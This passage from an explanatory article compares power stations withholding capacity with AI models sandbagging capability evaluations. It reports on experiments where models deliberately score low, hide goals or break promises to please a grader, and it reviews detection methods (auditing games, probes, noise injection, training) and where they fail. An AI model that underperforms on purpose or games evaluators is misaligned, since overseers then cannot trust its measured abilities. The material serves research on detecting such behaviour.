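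Harmless tests can help separate these possibilities. Suppose the model also takes ten harmless tests of similar difficulty and matches its reference scores on average. If the prediction error is the same for both groups of tests, it cancels out when the groups are compared, leaving a sampling error of about 1.6 points. The five-point difference is then about three times the sampling error and deserves an explanation.

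The evaluator must choose the tests before seeing the results. Otherwise it could pick the ten worst scores out of 40 and find a shortfall in almost any model. It should combine a model's results across tests if it suspects the model of sandbagging. If it suspects the developer, it should also include the developer's other models, just as IESO combines stations under the same control.

The evaluator can pool the impact test too, by replacing all ten scores with their reference scores and checking whether any safeguards change. A five-point shortfall might make no difference on eight of the tests but move the model below a safety threshold on the other two.

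### How much a failed test says about motive

Neither test measures intent. Model A's results would look the same if it had sandbagged, if its developer had arranged the low score, or if the evaluator had elicited its abilities badly. A failed conduct test does make sandbagging more likely, but how much more depends on how common sandbagging is.

Suppose 20 out of 1,000 models sandbag by 20 points on the hacking test. With a 12-point threshold and a combined error of six points, the conduct test would flag about 18 of them, along with about 24 of the 980 honest models. Fewer than half of the flagged models would be sandbagging, even though the test catches nine out of ten sandbagging models. If only two of the 1,000 models sandbagged, the test would flag about 24 honest models and two sandbagging ones.

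These odds would be too poor to justify a fine or a public accusation, but they could justify another day of testing.

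## Statistical studies of whether shortfalls follow incentives

A failed conduct test gives little evidence about why a station or model fell short, but a long record of shortfalls can give more. The price of electricity doesn't affect when pumps break, so if a station's faults become more common as its owner stands to gain more from them, breakdowns alone are a poor explanation.

Suppose the nuclear station in the invented market reports a 100 MW fault on 5 of 100 mild evenings and 15 of 100 hot afternoons. Its owner would gain nothing by withholding on those evenings, but $23,000 an hour on those afternoons. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide only a few times in a hundred. An investigator might estimate that about ten of the afternoon faults were false, but couldn't say which ten. The extra faults might also be real, if pumps fail more often in hot weather. Researchers therefore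 look for changes in the reward that could affect fault reports only through the owner's incentive to withhold.

### Outage reports in Sweden, Germany and Austria

*Strategic withholding through production failures* (Fogelberg and Lazarczyk, 2014) applied this idea to Sweden. Companies on Nord Pool, the Nordic electricity market, must publish a message about any change of more than 100 MW that lasts over an hour. In 2011 and 2012, they published 1,327 messages about failures affecting Sweden, of which 464 reported a new failure and 863 updated an earlier report.

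Comparing failures with prices directly could mislead, because high prices may tempt owners to run their stations hard enough to break them. Fogelberg and Lazarczyk used temperature to avoid this problem. Much of Sweden's heating is electric, so cold weather raises demand for electricity and therefore its price. Engineers design Nordic power stations for cold weather, so an ordinary winter's day shouldn't break them. The researchers first estimated how much each day's temperature would move the price, then tested whether failure messages followed that part of the price. They could also discard messages that blamed freezing or other unusual weather.

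Oil and gas stations reported more failures when cold weather raised the price, while nuclear and hydropower stations did not. Strategic owners would produce this pattern, because an oil or gas station is expensive to run, so its owner loses little by switching it off. In the article published in 2019, Fogelberg and Lazarczyk used rain and snowfall as well as temperature, because a dry year leaves less water for hydropower and raises prices. Each one-euro rise in the price was associated with 5.2% more failure reports from gas stations and 6.3% more from oil stations. They calculate that, at that rate, a €15 rise would almost double the reports from oil stations.

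The price had a larger effect on follow-up messages than on first reports, though in the 2014 draft the difference was tiny for oil. Some owners may therefore have had a real fault and deliberately delayed the repair. A regulator would find that harder to prove than an invented fault.

Using temperature in the analysis does not rule out a more innocent explanation. Oil stations start up mainly when demand is high, and they have few chances to break down while switched off. In the draft's data, 56 of the 75 oil messages came between October and mid-March. Fogelberg and Lazarczyk allowed for the market's total output, but that doesn't show how many hours the oil stations ran. Nuclear stations run most of the time, so this explanation would also predict no effect for them. Counting failures per hour of operation would help to separate strategic withholding from heavier use.

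According to Xu and colleagues, *Strategic Capacity Withholding through Failures in the German-Austrian Electricity Market* (Bergler, Heim and Hüschelrath, 2017) also found that outages rose with prices, as did Durmaz, Acar and Kızılkaya in Turkey in 2024. Similar results from several countries make it less likely that the Swedish result was a fluke. But all these studies compare outages with the market price, not with what each company stood to gain.

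### Missing output and profit in Germany

Xu and colleagues compared the missing output of their 40 German units with the gain that the net-profit formula predicted. They left out hours with a reported outage, so they were looking for units that were available and profitable but switched off.

To find such hours, they simulated each unit's most profitable schedule at the actual market prices, allowing for the costs of fuel, carbon permits and starting up, and for the lowest level at which the unit could run. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times with slightly different assumptions about fuel costs, efficiency and cold starts, and kept an hour only if at least 95% of the runs agreed on whether the unit should be on or off. The units did what the simulation predicted in 82.5% of the remaining cases. They were off when they should have been on in 8%, and on when they should have been off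 in 9.5%.

The researchers then used a logit regression, a standard way to estimate how the chance of a yes-or-no outcome changes with something else. Here the outcome was whether a unit that should have been running was off. From 727,741 observations, they obtained:

ln(odds that the unit is off) = −1.166 + 0.0102 × net profit per MW withheld

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a 24% chance means odds of 24 to 76. Each extra euro of net profit raises the odds by about 1%, which is less than a one percentage point rise in probability. For example, going from zero to one euro of profit increases the chance that the unit is off from 23.8% to 23.9%. The table shows the equation's predictions over a wider range.

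| Net profit per MW withheld (€ per hour) | Share of cases with at least this profit | Predicted chance that the unit is off |
|---|---|---|
| −94 | 89% | 11% |
| 0 | 18% | 24% |
| 5 | 10% | 25% |
| 31 | 1% | 30% |
| 195 | 0.001% | 70% |

The regression predicts that a unit will be off about a quarter of the time even at zero net profit, when its company has nothing to gain by withholding. Honest reasons or errors in the simulation must account for most of those hours. At a net profit of €31, which only 1% of cases reach, the prediction is just six percentage points higher. Even if profit caused the whole increase, four in five of the units off at that level would have been off anyway. The 70% figure would apply to only about seven observations, so it depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

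Net profit also explains little of the overall pattern. The regression's pseudo-R², which measures how much adding net profit improves the fit to the data, is 3.1%. Xu and colleagues expected a low figure, because withholding should be an exception in a mostly competitive market. But with so many observations, even a weak relationship can be statistically significant. A regulator could use this result to choose which companies to examine, but not to show that a company withheld a particular unit in a particular hour.

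Companies that stood to gain from a lower price did the opposite. Each extra euro a company could gain overall by running a unit at a loss raised the odds that the unit was on by about 0.3%, with a pseudo-R² of 0.6%. Xu and colleagues interpret the two results as evidence of systematic abuse of market power, though German authorities investigating suspected withholding reached a different conclusion.

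### Could thin margins explain the pattern?

The measured incentive to withhold a unit is higher when its profit margin is thin, but barely profitable units are also the easiest to misjudge. Suppose the market price is €61 and researchers estimate a unit's running cost at €60. If the true cost is €62, the owner is right to leave the unit off, but the researchers may count its output as missing. At a market price of €160, the same €2 error would make no difference. Missing output could therefore appear to follow the incentive even if nobody withheld anything.

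Xu and colleagues' examples show how much this error could matter. The cases with net profits of −€94 and €5 differ only in the unit's margin, yet the predicted chance that the unit is off rises from 11% to 25%. Making the supply curve five times as steep adds another five percentage points. Much of the variation in the measured incentive therefore comes from the margin, the part of the formula most exposed to this kind of error.

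Owners also have honest reasons to be cautious about such units. The simulation assumes they know prices weeks ahead, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real operators may be more reluctant to start a unit that might only break even.

The researchers' main safeguard is the 95% rule. Suppose a unit's simulated costs average €60 and typically vary by €3. Ignoring start-up costs, 95% of the runs would keep the unit on only if the price was about €65 or more, so the researchers would discard an hour with a price of €61. They also counted a unit as missing only if it was completely off, since technical problems can keep a unit running below full output. They treated every reported outage as genuine, which missed any false reports but reduced the risk of suspecting an honest owner.

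The relationship between profit and missing output appeared in all six years and for both coal and gas. Ten of the 15 companies withheld more when withholding was profitable and ran more units at a loss when doing that was profitable overall. The other five showed one of these patterns. Withholding still followed the estimated profit when Xu and colleagues assumed that companies had sold only 70% or none of their output forward.

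These checks do not settle the objection. If researchers underestimate a unit's cost by €10 in every run, every run will give a similar wrong result. The mistake will still matter most when margins are thin, and it may recur every year. The yearly results offer some support for this explanation. Each euro of profit had about five times as much effect in 2019 as in 2022. Xu and colleagues suspect that companies were more careful in 2022 because regulators were watching them during the gas crisis. But fuel was also far more expensive that year, so an error of a few per cent in a unit's cost came to more euros. An extra euro of margin would then have been a weaker guide to whether the unit should run, which would also weaken the measured effect.

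A better check would hold the margin fixed. Researchers could compare two similar units with the same margin in the same hour, one owned by a company with a lot of unsold output and the other by a company that had sold all its output forward. If thin margins were the whole explanation, both units would be off equally often, whereas if companies withheld strategically, the first company's unit would be off more. Xu and colleagues' main regression cannot separate these explanations because it combines the margin and the unsold output in a single figure for net profit.

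### A follow-up based on imports

Xu and Stiewe (2026) avoid part of this problem in *Competitive effects of transmission constraints in the German electricity market*. They asked whether German generating units were unavailable more often when the country had little spare capacity to import electricity. Imports limit how far a German company can raise the price, and spare import capacity can be measured without estimating a unit's costs.

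The study covered 25 units from 2022 to 2024. A company that withholds capacity can use up import room, so Xu and Stiewe used wind, solar power and electricity demand in neighbouring countries to isolate changes in import room that German companies had not caused. When import room was already scarce, losing another gigawatt (1,000 MW) of it raised the odds of suspected withholding by 15%. They also corrected for grid operators' orders to reduce output, because an owner following such an order can appear to be withholding. The 2025 study could not make this correction. However, Xu and Stiewe could match only 15 of the 25 units to records of these orders, and assumed that the other ten had received none.

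The result supports the strategic explanation only modestly. A simpler regression without the data from neighbouring countries showed no significant effect. Xu and Stiewe think this is because their measure of import room left out trade with Denmark and Switzerland. When they divided the hours into ten bands by import room, no band differed significantly from the comparison band.

Errors in estimated costs could also distort the result. Expensive units often run when imports are high, so if researchers consistently underestimated those units' costs, false alarms would cluster in the hours when import room was scarce. Leaving out any single unit kept the result within its original margin of error, but some units were missing so often that Xu and Stiewe suspect false alarms among them.

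### Setting the reward for an AI model

Economists have to wait for the weather or demand to change a power-station owner's reward, but an AI evaluator can vary a model's incentive by giving it the same questions with different statements about what will happen if it scores well. If the evaluator assigns the statements at random, the questions under each statement will be equally hard on average. The evaluator then compares the model with itself instead of with a reference score, which rules out errors like those in the German cost estimates.

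Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke and colleagues gave models arithmetic questions and documents that made either a high or a low score undesirable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and o1 all scored lower when the documents penalised high scores. Developers have since replaced these models, but researchers still use the design.

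In *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, Chaudhary (2026) tested three other older models on arithmetic, word problems, science questions and programming. In one condition, a document warned that a low score would lead developers to remove an ability from the model. In another, the document warned that a score above 50% would do so. This plain warning against high scores had little effect. No model's score on any test was more than 4.4 percentage points lower under this warning than under the opposite one, and a few scores were higher.

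Chaudhary then had another AI model repeatedly rewrite the warning to push scores down. GPT-4o-mini's arithmetic score fell from 97.8% to 4%, which is far below chance, so the model must have been avoiding the right answers. An evaluator who had tried only the plain warning would have concluded that GPT-4o-mini did not respond to consequences.

The rewritten warnings are harder to interpret, however. The other AI model had optimised them to lower scores, so they may have worked partly as instructions to fail. To rule this out, Chaudhary replaced the reasoning behind each wrong answer with reasoning the same model had written under the warning against low scores. This restored the right answer in 99.3% of cases. But sound reasoning usually leads to the right answer, so the replacement would have helped regardless of what had caused the mistake. A stronger control would use equally elaborate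 warnings against low scores. If the wording alone disrupted the model, its score should fall under those too.

Question difficulty also mattered. On the science questions, GPT-4o-mini's reasoning often showed that it intended to answer wrongly, but it then answered correctly. A small drop in score can therefore hide many failed attempts to underperform.

### When the model doubts the consequence

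The sandbagging experiment in *Propensities Please* shows how much such tests depend on whether the model believes the stated consequence. The researchers instructed the model, Kimi K2.6, to pursue a goal and conceal it, because none of the 13 models they first examined reliably hid its intentions without being told to.

The researchers used Kimi's written reasoning to judge whether it believed the note linking each question to dangerous capabilities. Before the extra training, Kimi believed the note in 42% of attempts and doubted it in 50%, and the rest were unclear. It sandbagged about 95% of the time when it believed the note and 6% of the time when it doubted it, which explains the overall rate of 43%. After training on synthetic documents, Kimi believed the note in 96% of attempts and sandbagged in nearly all of them. The training seems to have worked mainly by removing doubt, since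 Kimi had already sandbagged almost every time it believed the note.

If a model never sandbags when it doubts a statement, the effect on its average score is roughly:

measured drop = share of attempts in which the model believes the statement × drop when it believes it

Suppose a model would lower its score by 30 points if it believed the statement, but believes it only one time in ten. Its average score then falls by three points. With 200 questions under each statement, the difference between the two scores has a sampling error of about five points, so the evaluator would probably miss the drop. A model that ignored the statement would be just as hard to detect.

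Distrust can also hide the effect. A model that recognised the two statements as a test for sandbagging might do its best under both to look honest. A model that had learned to expect a penalty for high scores might disbelieve any reassurance and hold back under both. The evaluator would see no difference between the statements in either case, even though only the second model had hidden its ability. A study that looked only for changes between hours would likewise miss a power company that withheld the same capacity in every hour.

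### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Researchers can avoid relying on the prompt by training different beliefs into two copies of the same model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether models do what their grader rewards when users or developers want something else. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's work. The researchers trained each copy on one of two matching sets of synthetic documents, which made opposite claims about what the grader rewards.

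They kept the claims out of the prompt for two reasons. The claims were false and often implausible, so a model that read them there would probably disbelieve them. A capable model might also recognise the claims as a test and do whatever it thought the evaluator wanted. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the user's preferred coding style.

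The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. In one coding task, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work.

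| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Comparing a trained copy with the original model could have been misleading. Both copies of the earlier version broke the promise less often than the original did, probably because the documents had drawn attention to honesty. Comparing the two copies with each other removes much of this side effect, since both were trained on similar documents.

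Højmark and colleagues also checked whether the later version had simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. On 14 coding tests, it favoured the grader over users or developers more strongly than the earlier version did. Its response to documents describing disagreements that did not involve the grader had changed comparatively little. The method also picked out a model known to chase rewards. Beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 86 points on average in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

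An evaluator could adapt this study to test for sandbagging. One copy of the model would learn that high scores on a dangerous-capability test lead to restrictions, and the other would learn that scores have no consequences. If the second copy scored higher on dangerous tasks while both scored the same on harmless ones, the model's performance would seem to depend on the consequences it expected.

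### What the extra training might change

The extra training could itself lower a score. *Propensities Please* found that training on synthetic documents often damaged models' reasoning, and added a training step to limit the damage. In the sandbagging experiment, Kimi never sandbagged on the questions without the note, before or after training, which suggests that the documents had not simply made it worse at data analysis.

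Teaching a model that high scores bring penalties may give it a new reason to sandbag. In an honesty test, *Propensities Please* gave an ordinary model the same kind of training as a model known to seek rewards, and the ordinary model did not start to misbehave. Training the reward-seeking model on unrelated documents had no significant effect either. These checks are reassuring, but they used a different model and task from the sandbagging experiment.

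Even a clear difference between the copies would show only what the model does when it holds a certain belief. To judge whether the original model's score was too low, the evaluator would need to compare it with the score of the copy trained to expect no consequences. If that copy did better on dangerous tasks but not on harmless ones, the original had probably held back. If it did no better, the training might have failed to change the model's belief, so the evaluator could not rule out sandbagging. The evaluator would also need permission to train the model, which developers do not always give outsiders.

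### Moving the threshold

Most of these AI experiments compare two conditions, whereas the German study followed companies' behaviour across a wide range of profits. Evaluators could similarly vary the score at which a penalty begins. Suppose a model scores 90% when nothing depends on the result. The evaluator then tells it in separate trials that restrictions begin at 40%, 60% or 80%, and it scores 37%, 56% and 77% respectively. Deliberate underperformance would be by far the best explanation, because the questions are equally hard and only the threshold changes. Confusion caused by the warnings could lower the scores, but it would not explain why each one falls just below the threshold.

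This test would not expose a developer that had trained its model to fail regardless of the stated consequences, because the model's score would not change with them. An investigator would have to look for a pattern across many models. If developers were arranging low scores, results might cluster just below the thresholds for stronger safeguards, with unusually few just above. But an investigator might have only a few dozen leading models to compare, far fewer than the German researchers' 700,000-plus observations, and could wait years before such a cluster could be distinguished from chance.

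## Experiments on AI models trained to hide ability

Economists who study outages can seldom find out which were genuine, but AI researchers can test a detector on models they have trained to score below their real ability. Researchers call them "model organisms", by analogy with the flies and mice that biologists study.

Many models trained to hide ability have a password. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to give poor answers unless the prompt contained a particular string of text. Researchers can use the password to see a model's real ability, so they know how much it underperforms and why. Those early models were fairly easy to unlock without the password. Taylor and colleagues note that training on a few correct examples recovered the hidden ability, and Jang and colleagues say that reinforcement learning mostly worked too. Later studies have tested detectors on harder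 cases.

### The auditing game

In the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues published in December 2025, a red team of three or four people trained five models and chose five tests, covering general reasoning, programming, hacking, advanced science and tic-tac-toe. A blue team of the same size had to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging, and say on which tests, without knowing how the red team had trained the models.

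The rules ensured that each model was clearly either sandbagging or harmless. A sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some test with its password than without it. A harmless model could score no more than five points below the model the red team had started from. The red team could give any model odd habits that did not affect its score, as decoys. For comparison, the blue team had a small model it knew to be honest.

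In the first of two phases, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, change their prompts and examine their internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

| Model | What the red team had built | Blue team's estimate of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid its ability on many tests | 25% | 96% |
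| Oak | Hid its ability only on hacking, and had the same odd habits as Baobab | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives and repeated the answer options | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless: a copy of the honest comparison model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the blue team was right only about Oak. It reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was the most concerning of the five. After the second phase, it was right about Cedar and Maple but had switched to a wrong answer on Oak. Labelling all five models harmless would have been correct for three of them.

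The percentages probably overstate the blue team's confidence. To win, it had to give every sandbagging model at least 90% and every harmless one no more than 50%, which encouraged extreme answers. It also ran out of time before it could train Yew at all, or train Oak on hacking. Taylor and colleagues later did this training and concluded that it would probably have led the team to clear Yew and catch Oak.

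The false alarms are harder to excuse. In a practice game with simpler models and no decoys, the blue team had not wrongly accused any model. In the real game, an automated reader flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as a possible attempt to aim for 50% and avoid suspicion. The blue team also grew suspicious of Yew because it kept repeating commands that had already failed. But Yew was the honest comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. Its apparent size had led the blue team to expect too much of it, so it seemed to fall short only because the reference was wrong.

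### Ten methods, ten results

The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* divides the ten methods into those that need only the model's outputs, those that look inside the model, and those that train it. The researchers tried the three methods marked with an asterisk only after the game, when they already knew the answers, so those results are weaker evidence.

| Method | What the evaluator does | Result |
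|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Looks for implausible mistakes | Missed Cedar and accused harmless models |
| Changing the prompt | Looks for wording that raises the score | Gave a correct hint about Oak, but raised harmless models' scores as much |
| Sampling the user's side | Has the model write the user's or developer's messages, in case it reveals something | Unreliable |
| Deception probes | Looks for internal activity associated with lying | Pointed to Cedar, missed Oak and gave false alarms |
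| Sandbagging probes* | Looks for activity associated with deliberate failure | About as useful as deception probes |
| Adding noise* | Disturbs the model and looks for a higher score | Small rises, whether or not the model was hiding anything |
| Sparse autoencoders* | Splits internal activity into features that people can interpret | Found some suspicious features, but also one in an honest model |
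| Training on the same test | Trains the model on one correct example | Recovered the hidden ability in both models, but improved some harmless ones |
| Training on another test | Checks whether the improvement carries over | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training against refusals | Trains the model to comply with harmful requests | Recovered nothing |

Five models from one game are too few to estimate how often any method fails, and both sandbagging models were derived from Llama-3.3-70B. The game shows that a method can catch a model that hides its ability on every kind of task and still miss one that hides it on only one kind. The second case is more worrying for an evaluator testing for hacking ability.

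### Looking for scores below chance

The below-chance test from forensic neuropsychology was not among the ten. It needs only multiple-choice answers, so any outside evaluator could use it. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, three small models answered 500 questions in each of four subjects. Every question had ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. When the models were prompted to underperform, none of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

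Two of the models largely ignored the instruction to underperform, but their scores fell as low as 2.4% when the prompt told them to choose the answer least likely to be correct. They were therefore capable of avoiding right answers. The third model, Llama-3-8B, scored lower when told to underperform, but it mostly chose options E and F regardless of which option was correct.

The questions might have had unusually tempting wrong answers in those positions. Cacioli (2026) tested this in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* by rotating the options on 2,000 questions. Llama-3-8B chose E on 51.2% of questions in the original order and 49.9% after the rotation. With the options rotated, it scored 4.3% when the right answer was at A and 72.1% when it was at E, far above the 38% it had scored when answering honestly.

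The preference was less consistent on individual questions, where the model chose the same letter before and after the rotation 37.3% of the time. Cacioli had set 50% in advance as the threshold for confirming a fixed rule. The evidence for a general preference for the middle letters is much stronger.

An evaluator could count how often a model chooses each letter with almost no extra work. It's less clear how often this would help, because only one of the three models showed the pattern, and nobody has measured how often other kinds of stressful prompt produce it in an honest model. Cacioli also expects the method to work less well on more sophisticated models, which may choose wrong answers by their content. Clinicians have a similar difficulty. People who fake an impairment rarely score below chance, so examiners combine several tests.

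### Disturbing a model with noise

A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which training sets. If researchers add a small random amount to each weight, an ordinary model usually gets worse. A sandbagging model may get better at first, because the noise can disrupt whatever makes it hold back before it damages the ability underneath. Researchers measure the effect as:

improvement ratio = best score with noise ÷ score without noise

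*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that trying a range of noise levels with five random draws consistently raised the scores of sandbagging models. In 61% to 100% of trials, depending on the model, a single draw produced a larger improvement than any the researchers had seen in the same model when it was answering normally.

The effect was much weaker in the auditing game's models. Taylor and colleagues had typically seen a ratio of about 2 in models prompted to sandbag, but Cedar and Oak averaged 1.09 on tasks where they were hiding ability and 1.04 on tasks where they were performing well. At those ratios, a model that scores 50% would rise to about 55% and 52% respectively. Because the ratio uses the best of many noisy scores, luck alone can push it above 1.

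Noise therefore seems better at exposing a model instructed to fail than one trained to fail. It also needs many runs, which become expensive when each task takes a model hours.

### Reading internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small program that looks for a pattern in them. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

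probe score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

To set the probe's weights, researchers record a model's activations while it makes statements as an honest character and then as a dishonest one. They choose weights that give the dishonest statements higher scores, then apply the probe to the model's test answers.

In the auditing game, deception probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests, and no other model's scores were so consistently high. But the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on this. The team had checked each probe by telling the model to sandbag and seeing whether the probe score rose. Oak's score didn't rise, so the team rightly ignored that probe, but this left them with no internal evidence about Oak.

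A probe may also learn the wrong pattern. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues found in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) that probes that had learned to tell a sandbagging model from the original also flagged about 99% of the examples from models with harmless extra training as sandbagging. Such a probe would be useless to an evaluator, because developers give almost every model extra training.

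Results also depend on whether a model was prompted or trained to lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared lie detection on prompted models and on 13 models that the researchers had trained to lie. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.5. The three detectors that did not read the models' reasoning had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85 on the prompted lies. On the trained models, two fell to about 0.5 and the third to 0.65. An AI judge that read the trained models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed what they believed.

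Newer probes have done much better on a similar problem. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations covering many kinds of falsehood. They then tested the probes on two models that denied having a particular hidden goal, one lying and one telling the truth. They removed the models' written reasoning so that the two transcripts had the same structure. The best probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials, which no reader could have done from the text alone.

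These figures come from a test on hidden goals and may not hold for hidden abilities. If they did, and 20 of 1,000 models were sandbagging, the probe would flag about 19 of them and 29 honest models. The conduct test in the earlier example did roughly as well, flagging 18 sandbagging models and 24 honest ones. Because the two methods rely on different evidence, a model that failed both would deserve much more suspicion than one that failed only one.

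A lie detector can also miss sandbagging because a model can fail a task without stating anything false, for example by running the wrong command in a hacking task. An evaluator could ask the model afterwards whether it had tried its best, and apply the probe to its answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues used follow-up questions like this to train their probes.

### Changing internal activity

Researchers can also alter the activations to see whether the ability returns. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, made three models sandbag in four ways: with a prompt, with training on examples, with reinforcement learning, and with circuit breaking, which pushes a model's internal activity away from its original pattern. According to their theory, early layers record whether to answer badly and a later layer uses that record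 to choose the answer. Correcting the record in between should restore the ability. They measured:

recovery = (score after the change − score while hiding) ÷ (full score − score while hiding)

Changing a single layer restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs with the first three kinds of sandbagging. The median recovery was 96% of the gap between hidden and full ability, which would bring a model that can score 90% but scores 20% while hiding back to about 87%. On the circuit-broken models, changing a single layer failed at every layer. Tan and colleagues recovered those models' ability by inserting the activity that the password produces.

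Both methods need information that an evaluator normally lacks. To find the right change, the researchers compared each model's activity when it hid its ability with its activity when it answered honestly. An evaluator who suspects a model of hiding ability doesn't know whether the model has ever answered honestly.

### Training as an order to run

An operator that doubts a station's capacity can order it to run. The closest equivalent for an AI model is training it on correct answers, because both methods produce the missing output instead of inferring it from other evidence. In the auditing game, the blue team took one correct solution from a stronger model, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and kept the version that scored highest. This recovered Cedar's hidden ability on every test. When Taylor and colleagues later did the same with a hacking task, Oak's score rose by 35 points.

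They therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging, even if they can't tell whether there was any. Of the methods in the game, this training would have helped most with choosing safeguards. The AI Security Institute still wants better detection, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

Training does not always work so well. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of recovering ability. The researchers' own method concerns attention heads, which carry information from one word to another within a model. They recorded which heads were active together when a model answered honestly and when it sandbagged. Groups of heads that normally worked together were less closely connected during sandbagging. Switching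 off the heads that had changed most recovered some ability and lowered the model's scores when it answered honestly by at most 1.25 points. The researchers then trained small adjustments to those heads on correct examples, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

The table gives the resulting scores for three models from the Mistral family. Scores in different columns are not comparable because the models and tests differ.

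| Method | Told to sandbag by a prompt | Password-locked | Circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five correct examples in the prompt | 16% | 51% | 28% |
| Adding noise | 33% | 16% | 0% |
| Training the whole model | 68% | 18% | 29% |
| Training selected heads | 71% | 52% | 39% |

Training selected heads did best in every column, though on the password-locked model it barely beat putting five examples in the prompt, which requires no training. On another password-locked Mistral model, the five examples did better than training heads, by 58% to 52%. But the examples did not help with the model that had been prompted to sandbag, which scored 24% before any intervention. An evaluator who doesn't know how a model came to hide its ability would have to try several methods and use the highest score.

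The 18% for training the whole password-locked model is surprising because a single example was enough in the auditing game. The choice of examples may explain part of the difference, since Taylor and colleagues trained on a solution to the test they were using, while Niyigaba and colleagues took theirs from a separate set of general-knowledge questions. If so, evaluators need correct solutions to the dangerous tasks themselves.

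Where no such solutions exist, as may be the case for open-ended research, evaluators may have to use reinforcement learning despite the risk of exploration hacking. Jang and colleagues trained models that resisted reinforcement learning, but training on good examples soon recovered the ability. In one experiment the examples came from a smaller model, so a supervisor may be useful even if it is weaker than the model it is testing. Tan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ryd and colleagues that trained models first on weak demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. The demonstrations could get a model to make a real attempt, which would give reinforcement learning some successes to build on.

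### Recovered ability or a new skill

A station that produces 300 MW when ordered to run must have had that capacity, but a model that passes a test after training may have learned how during the training. This happened in the auditing game's tic-tac-toe test. The computer opponent always played the same way, so the training example contained a winning sequence of moves, and most of the models reached nearly 100% after training on it. The hacking result is also ambiguous. Training raised Oak's score by 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13. The other 22 points came from new learning or from ability that ordinary prompting had failed to bring out, not from ability Oak was hiding.

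Researchers can use a model organism's password to get a score for comparison, but an evaluator of a real model has to separate recovery from learning in other ways. The blue team trained on a single example because it expected this to teach an honest model very little. This helped, but Baobab still gained ten points on the science questions, and the honest comparison model gained ten points on a set of reasoning tasks.

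An evaluator could therefore give an honest model of similar ability the same training and subtract its gain from the suspect model's. If the suspect model gained 35 points and the honest model gained 10, the remaining 25 would need an explanation. However, evaluators can misjudge which model is a fair comparison, as the blue team did with Yew.

Improvement on unrelated tests can be better evidence of hidden ability. After training on one science solution, Cedar improved by 17 points at hacking and 41 at tic-tac-toe. A science problem teaches little about either, so a general change in effort explains the gains better. However, the honest comparison model also gained ten points at reasoning after training on a programming example, and Oak, which hid only one ability, improved very little on unrelated tests.

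*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a more general measure: the amount of information about a task, in bits, that training stores in a model. Suppose a model knows the answers to 1,000 four-option questions but always gives a wrong one. It needs to learn only one thing, which is to give the answer it already knows. A model that didn't know any of the answers would have to memorise them all:

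1,000 × log₂ 4 = 2,000 bits

A large improvement from very little information would suggest that the ability was already there. The paper uses simplified models to work out when the measure can distinguish the two cases.

Training reveals an ability if the model could already produce the behaviour, and creates one if it couldn't. The type of training doesn't settle which happened. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good demonstrations can give a model skills it would not have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more common. An evaluator could check for existing ability by running a task hundreds of times before training. Even one success too complex to be luck would show that the ability existed. Failure on every run would be weaker evidence that the ability was missing,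 because a sandbagging model might fail every time.

Whether a training example revealed a skill or taught it matters less for choosing safeguards. If one example makes a model good at hacking, anyone able to train the model could give it that ability.

### Do trained models resemble models that would choose to hide?

The red team trained Cedar and Oak to fail, much as a dishonest developer might, so the auditing game is a fairly realistic test of developer sandbagging. Its results may apply less well to a model that sandbags for its own reasons, because Cedar and Oak never had to decide whether to sandbag, on which tasks, or by how much.

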